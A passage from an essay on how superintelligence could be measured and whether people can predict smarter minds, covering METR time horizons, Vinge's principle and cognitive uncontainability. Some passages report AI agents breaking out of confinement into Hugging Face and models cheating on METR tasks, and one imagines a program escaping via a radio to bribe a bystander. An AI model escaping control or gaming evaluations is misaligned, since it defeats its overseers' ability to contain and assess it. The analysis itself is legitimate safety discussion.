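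Nothing in the definition refers to people, so in principle it applies as well to a superintelligence as to a thermostat, but nobody can calculate it. No general method can find the shortest program that does a given job, because ruling out the shorter candidates would require knowing which of them eventually stop, and no method can determine that for every program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that we can calculate values closer and closer to the true one but can never know how close they are. The paper's approximation replaces the infinite sum with an average over a sample of randomly generated programs.

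The score also depends on the programming language (technically, the reference machine). A language with a built-in command for chess can simulate a chess opponent in a few digits, while another might need thousands. A program in one language will run in another if somebody adds a translator, so K can differ between languages by no more than the translator's length. But a 100-digit translator could still change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. With a suitable language, a chess specialist could outscore a much more versatile agent, and the formula does not determine which language is right.

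The score also has a maximum. The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. If a decent agent scored 1/35, nothing could be more than 35 times as intelligent. Urban's machine, 170,000 times more intelligent than a human, would be impossible on this scale unless humans scored less than 1/170,000.

A superintelligence could still be much more powerful than we are. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 digits long can add at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. If the shortest program for a realistic simulation of the human body were at least that long, curing every disease in the simulation would add almost nothing to the score. The formula may be a good definition of intelligence in general, but the differences that people care about could have almost no effect on the score.

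Humans have already defined the agent at the top of the scale. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter predecessor of *Universal Intelligence*, relates the measure to Hutter's theory of AIXI, a provably optimal agent. AIXI considers every program that fits what it has observed so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits in about a line of mathematics, yet no possible mind, including a superintelligence, could score higher if the measure uses the same programming language as AIXI. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it and nobody can work out exactly what it would do.

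### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, though it need not be faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

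Speed is easy to put in numbers. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person does a year's thinking in under nine hours. Hardware comparisons give some idea of what might be possible. The guide reports Bostrom's estimates that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons and signal each other about two million times faster. A whole mind would not necessarily speed up as much, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, and a computer may need many steps to reproduce what one of them does.

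The number of copies is also easy to state, but what they would achieve is harder to state. If a tenth of a project must be done one step at a time, even an unlimited number of copies could finish it at most ten times faster than one could. The guide's example is looking up a fact online. One person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

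A commenter on the guide counted important discoveries using four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total number of discoveries hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can read only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million artificial scientists would probably not make a million times as many discoveries as one, though it would still be accurate to describe them as a million scientists.

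Quality is the difficult case because, according to the guide, there is no obvious way to double or triple the quality of a mind, partly because quality can improve in several directions. If a machine finds a proof that no mathematician could have found, we can't tell from the proof whether the machine is twice as good as a mathematician or fifty times as good.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) approaches the problem through studies of human expertise. If we knew what makes experts better than novices, we could ask how much more of it a machine might have. Sotala finds that experts are better mainly because they have learned many patterns, which they use to recognize what matters in a situation, and because they can mentally simulate how it might develop. A firefighter planning a rescue, for example, might imagine attaching a harness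 at various points and picture the strain each would put on the victim.

Some of the research yields numbers. One study that Sotala cites found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. When Poland was changing to a market economy, a professor forecast the results fairly well with a simulation based on inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less expert economists could name only two of these factors and relied mostly on their political views. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so a machine might run far larger simulations than the professor could.

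Forecasting tournaments measure differences in accuracy. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5, superforecasters scored 0.25 after their first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. Sotala thinks they probably did this without considering vastly more factors, since some split only a few hours a day among many questions.

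No known rule connects the two sets of numbers, so nobody knows how much a forecaster's score would improve if the number of causes in a simulation rose from three to 3,000. In some fields it might hardly improve. Sotala cites a survey that found experience made weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters good at their jobs but did little for stockbrokers, court judges or intelligence analysts, who rarely get clear feedback. Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not put a meaningful upper bound on AI in practice, but does not say how far above us a machine would be. The paper makes a quality superintelligence easier to picture, as a mind with more patterns and bigger simulations, but gives no unit for measuring its quality.

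### How long would a person take?

We can record which tasks a machine completes, even if we may not be able to put a number on the quality of its thinking. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rated tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR finds this horizon by fitting a curve of the same shape as Elo's, with the task in place of the opponent. A model will probably complete a task shorter than its horizon, just as a player will probably beat a lower-rated opponent.

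The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the machine works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. They are new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours.

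In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes how the horizon has grown. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. That is more than 1,400 times the figure for GPT-3.5, and anyone who has had a job can understand what a 12-hour task is.

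The measurements became much less precise at that point. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Testers need tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest they had. METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people an estimated eight hours or more, and METR now describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

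METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on work that requires judgment. For example, when Kinniment and colleagues asked the models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

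Horizons also vary with the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares METR's figures with data from inside two AI companies. It calculates that AI completes 80 percent of real tasks there only if they take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The tasks can be much longer if the required success rate is lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a time horizon needs to be given with the tasks and success rate it refers to.

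Multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that, for an AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Above that range, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hours themselves are not good units of ability either. Lewis notes that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, a few months apart, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing that led up to Opus 4.5.

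### Tasks that no human can finish

A deeper problem with using time horizons to measure superintelligence is that they require a human who can do the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that nobody METR tested completed some of its tasks, so METR used rough estimates of the human time for those. He recalculated the results to allow for this and for other uncertainties in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty is tolerable while most tasks have a measured human time, but it would not be if most of the times were guesses.

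We could extend the scale to teams, so that a task which takes a hundred engineers ten years counts as a thousand person-years. This would cover most of what civilisation has built. But a thousand person-years of work is often many small jobs, and METR says that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide it up. And when people have tried and failed, the years they spent give only a minimum. If mathematicians had worked on a problem for 5,000 person-years without success, a machine that solved it would have a horizon of at least 5,000 person-years on that problem, but nobody could say whether the true figure was 6,000 or 6 billion.

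Deutsch might reply that every solvable problem has some human time, the time a person would need to solve it, since people can carry out any computation given long enough. But that time depends enormously on the method. Computing a language model's hundred-word answer by hand would take a person millions of years, while writing a hundred words would take perhaps ten minutes. METR's times are for the methods that people know. If a machine solved a problem by a method nobody had thought of and then taught it to us, the human time might go from unknown to an afternoon, even though the machine's ability had not changed.

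The Remote Labor Index avoids this difficulty by comparing finished products. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and an agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

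A client can immediately understand these percentages, and they will remain meaningful until they approach 100, where they have the same defect as IQ. An agent whose work was always slightly better than the professional's would score 100 percent, and so would an agent that always produced the best design anyone had ever seen. To distinguish the two, judges would have to compare the agents' work directly, which works only as long as the judges can tell which is better.

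### The case against a single scale

Each of these numbers describes one kind of achievement. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that nobody can combine them into an overall score without making arbitrary choices. We would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure how well the machine does at each, and add up the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one method gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

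Suppose one machine scores 90 at mathematics and 40 at planning, while another scores 60 and 65. If mathematics counts for 70 percent of the total, the first machine has the higher total, 75 to 61.5. If planning counts for 70 percent, the second does, 63.5 to 55. No fact about the machines determines which weights to use. Legg and Hutter's formula does supply weights, but they depend on the choice of programming language, which is also arbitrary.

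Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that people overlook how narrow their own abilities are. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes a lot of processing, yet few people count it as intelligence. They call the human mixture of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and the mixtures found in AI "strange intelligence". An image classifier that can recognise thousands of objects may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think this mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do for optical illusions, and not that it is far below us, as a single scale of intelligence would suggest.

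Kevin Kelly had made a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a parrot. Scientists have no evidence that such an order exists. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension.

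That conclusion does not follow, because a third machine that scored 95 at both mathematics and planning would beat the other two under any weights. We could call it better overall without choosing any. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works in nearly the same way. Its phrase "virtually all domains" leaves a little room for argument, since someone could put enormous weight on the one thing that people still did better. But few people would accept that this one weakness made the machine no smarter than us.

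Kelly has a better argument against the existence of such a machine. He thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He writes that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is designed differently from the brain. They may be right, but they are predicting what engineers will build. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and we could still describe the machines that did exist, one ability at a time.

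There is also some evidence that a single number would work better for AI than they suggest. Their objection is strongest when different abilities are only weakly related. Lewis points out that current AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to summarise many tests in one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index ranks models sensibly, but its units are a convention, like those of IQ. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and then, after changing the scale, 150. Lewis also argues that the distances between models depend on which curve the statisticians assume, and that other curves fit the data just as well. So we may be able to say which of two models is more capable overall, but not by how much.

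### A profile instead of a score

A defender of the sufficiency claim can give up the single number and offer a list. An imaginary superintelligence might have the following profile:

| Measure | Imaginary machine |
|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 10,000 times a person's |
| Copies running at once | One million |
| Chess | 1,200 Elo points above the best human |
| Forecasting | As accurate 1,000 days ahead as superforecasters are 300 days ahead |
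| Software | Completes 90 percent of tasks that take a skilled person a year |
| Freelance projects | At least as good as the professional 99 percent of the time |

Every line uses a concept that people already have, and together the lines support definite conclusions. The copies would do ten billion person-years of thinking every year, which is more than everyone now alive could do. A world champion who played one of them a thousand times could expect about one point. Software companies that relied on human programmers would have trouble competing. These conclusions don't depend on the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to, because nobody has added the lines up. We learn far more from the lines than we would from an IQ of 3,500, and it is hard to see how someone who understood them could lack an adequate idea of how the machine differed from us.

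The profile leaves out the machine's goals, so we can't tell from it whether the ten billion person-years would go into medicine or weapons. It also leaves out how the machine thinks. And a success rate of 99 percent doesn't show which projects fail. We could guess that a human professional would fail at the hardest ones, but a strange intelligence might also fail at something a child could do.

We also can't tell from the profile what the abilities would achieve together, because it measures each one separately and not how they work together in the world. Lewis gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional. The measurable differences were small, but the differences in championships and earnings between the greatest players and the rest are huge. A machine with a modest lead on every measure might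 similarly win nearly every contest that mattered. Or its lead might count for little because it had to wait for experiments, as Pinker expected.

The list could also be missing an ability, as Bostrom's list of six tasks could. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we may fail to appreciate what it is doing. But if the machine kept achieving things that its measured abilities could not explain, people could infer that it had another ability, much as the colour-blind man did with the strangers who sorted his wool. They could even measure how much this ability contributed by comparing what the machine achieved with what its measured abilities had led them to expect. They would have to see those achievements first, though, and they would have a number for the ability without knowing what it was.

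## Can people predict what a smarter mind will do?

Someone could know every number in that profile and still have no idea what the machine would do next. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem. He never wrote what he considered the important sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his account of the letter, which *Vinge's Law* reproduces, Vinge advises other writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

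Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how they would think. Authors can get round the rule slightly by planting something in an early chapter that the hero will need later, choosing only puzzles the hero can solve, and deciding that a plan which sounds brilliant also works. A mind that is only faster than the author's is easier to write than one that thinks better because, as the novelist Larry Niven pointed out, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

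Vinge drew a much larger conclusion. In his essay *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that people would have to discard their old models once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. Campbell's objection, though, applies to what a superior mind does at each step, and less clearly to the result. A novelist writing about a brilliant general has trouble supplying the general's plan, but she could write "the war was over in a week" without planning any battles.

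### Copying Deep Blue

The same idea has a stricter form outside fiction. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, explains it using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play at least as well as it does by making the moves you predicted. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves. Its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

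A decent club player can often guess a chess engine's next move, for example when it recaptures a piece, but guessing all of its moves is much harder. Someone who guessed each move right 95 percent of the time would have only a 13 percent chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right, and one bad move can lose a game.

Researchers have come close to carrying out the copying strategy. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network trained to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluates every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. When it plays, the network does not search ahead through possible continuations as Stockfish does. Learning to predict Stockfish's evaluations approximately was still enough for it to reach grandmaster level, with a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

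Vinge's principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better than draw against them. Arbital's entry adds the condition "without machine aid". One reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. That is true, but the person would then be playing as well as Deep Blue, only extremely slowly.

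### Less sure of the move, surer of the result

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* is Arbital's term for the state of mind we enter when we think about a sufficiently intelligent program. We become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome they will lead to.

We can measure both kinds of confidence in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 2^n equally likely options has n bits. If a novice playing against an engine thinks its 30 legal moves are all equally likely, her uncertainty about its next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

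Now suppose the engine's rating is 800 points higher than hers, so that its expected score is 0.99. If we ignore draws and treat this as the probability p that the engine wins, her uncertainty about the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) = 0.08 bits.

She is about 60 times more uncertain about the next move than about how the game will end. Against an opponent of her own strength, her uncertainty about the result would be one bit. It falls to 0.44 bits if her opponent is rated 400 points higher, and to 0.01 bits if the gap is 1,200 points. Her uncertainty about each move stays at 4.9 bits because she has no idea what any opponent will play. A stronger player might narrow an equal opponent's next move to three or four plausible options, which is two bits or less, but her predictions would become less precise as her opponents improved.

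The novice's two beliefs seem to contradict each other. If all 30 moves really are equally likely, the engine is moving at random, and a random player would lose to almost anyone. Arbital addresses this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Your prediction for the next move is the same against either program, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

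You would also react differently to a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, you conclude that the move is better than you realized, and you expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves that tend to lead to wins, but you can't work out which moves those are, because nobody can trace the consequences of every possible move. Your knowledge of Deep Blue therefore affects your forecast of the result much more than your forecast of the move.

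Yudkowsky uses another chess example to ask what we are predicting when we call one person more skilled than another. He is a weak player, and if asked what Kasparov would do in a given position, he would name the best move he could find. He would name the same move for "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't affect which move he predicts, only how he expects their games to end. If he thinks Kasparov is 200 rating points stronger, he should expect Kasparov to score about 76 points in 100 games against Mr. G, and a score of 50 would be strong evidence that he was wrong. People can therefore test a claim that one mind is better than another even if they can't follow what either is thinking.

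A reader objected that there is nothing special about predicting that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves, since nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The two predictions require different knowledge. If we knew the chance of the ball going left or right at every bumper, we could calculate where it would end up without supposing that it was aiming for anything. But our probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would apply equally to a player who picked moves at random with those probabilities, and that player would lose. To predict that Kasparov will win, we also have to know that he is trying to. He will look for another way to win if somebody blocks his attack, while a pinball just comes to rest somewhere else if the hole is covered.

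We can predict a result from a goal and the ability to reach it, even when the thing we are predicting has little intelligence. For example, we can predict that a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near that temperature, but not exactly when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many guests arrive.

Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that "we are epistemically helpless and can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves", although Vinge's principle may sound like support for the incapacity claim. Arbital's position is easy to accept for chess, because we know the engine's goal, the rules, and the available moves, but we might know none of these things about a superintelligence.

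### If the goal is unknown

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well and knows the city. Suppose he is wrong about what she wants, and she has secretly arranged a party to keep him in town. Her driving skill then makes him more likely to miss his flight. An agent's competence makes our prediction worse when we are mistaken about its goal.

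We can still infer something without knowing the goal. Arbital describes a case in which we find a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could recognise that the cables carry electricity efficiently and conclude that someone very capable had designed the machine, even if we had no idea what it was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as energy. We can therefore predict that a superintelligence would probably want electricity, but not whether it would use the electricity to run hospitals or weapons factories.

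Another approach is to infer the goal from what the agent has done so far. If a short description, such as "wins chess games", fits the consequences of its past actions, we can expect its future actions to have similar consequences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out the limits of such predictions. They assume that an agent has an internal model of the world and always makes the best choice according to that model. An observer can see the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

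Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned their exact success rates in ordinary patients, which are 40 percent for A and 60 percent for B. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that both fit everything anyone has observed. In one, A would help 20 percent of the new patients and B would help 80 percent. In the other, A would help 80 percent and B would help 40 percent. An observer who knows that the AI wants to help as many patients as possible, and has a complete record of its behaviour, still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

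The observer can't be sure of the outcome either, because the AI has proved its competence only with ordinary patients, and its model could be wrong for the new ones.

The general results are stricter. If the agent knows that part of its environment has changed, but nobody has specified how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. The same is true if the observer does not know what the agent is trying to maximise and can't assume that this goal is related to anything on record. An observer who knows that the agent's real goal is closely correlated with a measured one may be able to rule out some decisions.

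These limits apply to dull agents as much as to brilliant ones, so they don't come from a gap in intelligence. They don't affect the prediction that a chess engine will win tomorrow, because the rules will be the same as today. They matter more for a superintelligence, which might act in conditions nobody has tested and might create some of those conditions itself.

### Options nobody thought of

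Someone who knows an agent's goal may still not know what the agent can do to achieve it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A top chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because she can't imagine everything it might do. It is containable for her off the board, because she knows that it can only output legal moves and so won't knock over the pieces. She needs no skill at chess to know this, only some knowledge of how the program is connected to the world.

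A player with more connections to the world has more ways to win. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with sweets, drugging them, moving a piece while they look away, and sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if they cheated. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out particular events.

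By this definition, noughts and crosses may be rich when played in a real room, though it is not on paper. Yudkowsky imagines a program that can only tie the game within the rules, but makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. Arbital proposes that we assume at least a one-in-three chance that any given superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are extremely limited. For example, it might only be able to report whether mathematical statements are provable from standard axioms.

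An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. A program that is less competent overall can surprise people if it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to explore. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's strange intelligences would often surprise people this way, so a machine's ability to surprise its makers is not good evidence that it has surpassed them.

There is also a strong form, in which we would not recognise the agent's strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. *Strong uncontainability* illustrates this with someone from the tenth century who wonders how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. He might suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not think of air conditioning, and even with an exact blueprint, he would have no reason to expect it to work until he learned how pressure affects temperature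 and how electricity can power a motor.

Unlike Urban's chimp, the man could learn all of it, as a Cro-Magnon could. So a strategy can be unrecognisable to us even if humans could form every concept it involves. Even if Premise 2 is false, a superintelligence that had only discovered more physics could do things we would never have anticipated. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have strategies that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work.

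The man from the tenth century could predict some results. If he knew that people in the future would want cool houses and be very good at getting what they wanted, he could correctly predict that they would have them. But by the same reasoning he might predict that alchemists would have learned to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Knowing what an agent wants and that it is highly capable isn't enough to predict that it will succeed, because the goal may be impossible. A chess player knows from the rules that checkmate is possible, but we know only some of the rules of the wider world, so we can't always tell whether a goal is possible there.

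The rules we know let us predict some things about any mind. We understand chemistry well enough to expect that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. We also have some weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, because the lack of any sign of aliens would be harder to explain if it were possible. We can make these predictions without knowing how a superintelligence would think. But they leave open a huge number of things it might do without breaking any physical law, especially by influencing people, whose psychology we understand much less well than chemistry.

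### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019) treats this kind of ignorance as a permanent limit. *Unpredictability of AI* defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

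This argument extends Vinge's principle from chess to every kind of decision. It works against someone who claims to predict every decision by thinking, but it doesn't rule out predicting many of them. If a superintelligence wants to answer correctly, a child can predict what it will say when asked for the sum of 2 and 2. When a problem has one obviously best solution, greater intelligence makes an agent more predictable. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict an AI's actions better than chance, and claims only that there is a limit to how accurately they can do so.

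His argument also does not cover outcomes, because the definition mentions only specific actions. He agrees that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero knew their programs would try to win, and that the programs did win. He cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted at a coarser level even though nobody can predict them in detail without running them step by step. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Triggernometry, he said a smarter system would beat him at chess but he could not name its moves, because "if I could, I would be at that level."

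He argues that unpredictable actions matter even when we know the goal, because infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. In chess, the winner's route to checkmate has no effect on anything after the game. But the passenger on the way to the airport would not want his friend to drive at 90 miles an hour past a school, and he cannot tell whether she will just because he is confident that they will arrive on time. The effects that an agent does not care about depend on actions we cannot predict, so Vingean uncertainty makes us more confident only about the outcomes the agent is aiming for.

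Yampolskiy has sometimes put his view more broadly. In September, he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "we don't really know how to predict future states of a greater mind." He was discussing why an AI might cause terrible suffering, and had just suggested that it could be curious about pain. This is uncertainty about the machine's goals, which his proof assumes we know, so the proof doesn't support the broader statement. Bostrom has disputed the broader view. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he thought the makers of a superintelligence would probably be able to influence its values, and that we could then use those values to predict roughly what the future would look like. That depends on the makers succeeding, which Yampolskiy thinks is impossible.

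But even Yampolskiy predicts what advanced AI will bring about. In the same interview, he said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they confirmed a prediction he had published in 2012, that AI would escape from any confinement. He had predicted the result without predicting which weakness the agents would exploit, much as a novice predicts that she will lose to Deep Blue. His forecast that superintelligence will lead to human extinction is the same kind of prediction.

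A different impossibility argument does apply to results. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) ask whether any method could tell in advance if an AI agent that can run computer programs will run a dangerous one. They describe a simple agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent will do harm, we would have to know whether the first program finishes. This is the halting problem, and no method can solve it for every program. For any proposed safety test, they also construct an agent that does the opposite of what the test predicts, as in Charlesworth's proof.

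If memory and running time are limited, as they are on any real computer, a general method does exist, but the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method. Franco and Gershenson's proofs do not depend on the agent being smarter than its overseers. Their first agent follows a simple two-step script, and even a superintelligence could not predict what every agent of this kind would do.

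The result is about methods that must work for every agent, and people can still predict what many particular agents will do. An agent that can only add numbers, for example, will never run a dangerous program. Developers could therefore build only agents whose behaviour they can check. But they would miss out on some benefits, like Conitzer's ants, who allowed humans to take only actions that an ant could recognise and so never got the antifungal drug.

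## What happens where machines already outperform people?

In a few fields machines already do better work than any person, so we have real cases to consider alongside Conitzer's imaginary ants and Nagel's imaginary nine-year-olds. People have tried to learn from the machines' work, check it and find mistakes in it. In each case we can ask whether they managed to describe what the machine did, predict it or understand it.

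### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, so it could have developed concepts unlike ours. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many familiar human concepts in the program's neural network. Davidson thought we need this sort of broad overlap before we can notice any differences.

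In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between AlphaZero's chess concepts and those of human players. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that a position can lie more or less far along it. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two. For example, if the chosen lines always led to more active pieces, the search would find a direction for piece activity.

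Many of these directions represented concepts that people already had, or patterns that fitted only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. That eliminated 27.1 percent of the remainder.

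Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

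| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These scores measure prediction as well as learning, because solving a puzzle meant naming the move AlphaZero would play. In positions chosen for their unfamiliar ideas, some of the best players in the world predicted a quarter of its moves, and nearly half after seeing a few examples. Vinge's principle implies that they could not have predicted every move without playing as well as AlphaZero, but they could get better at predicting its moves.

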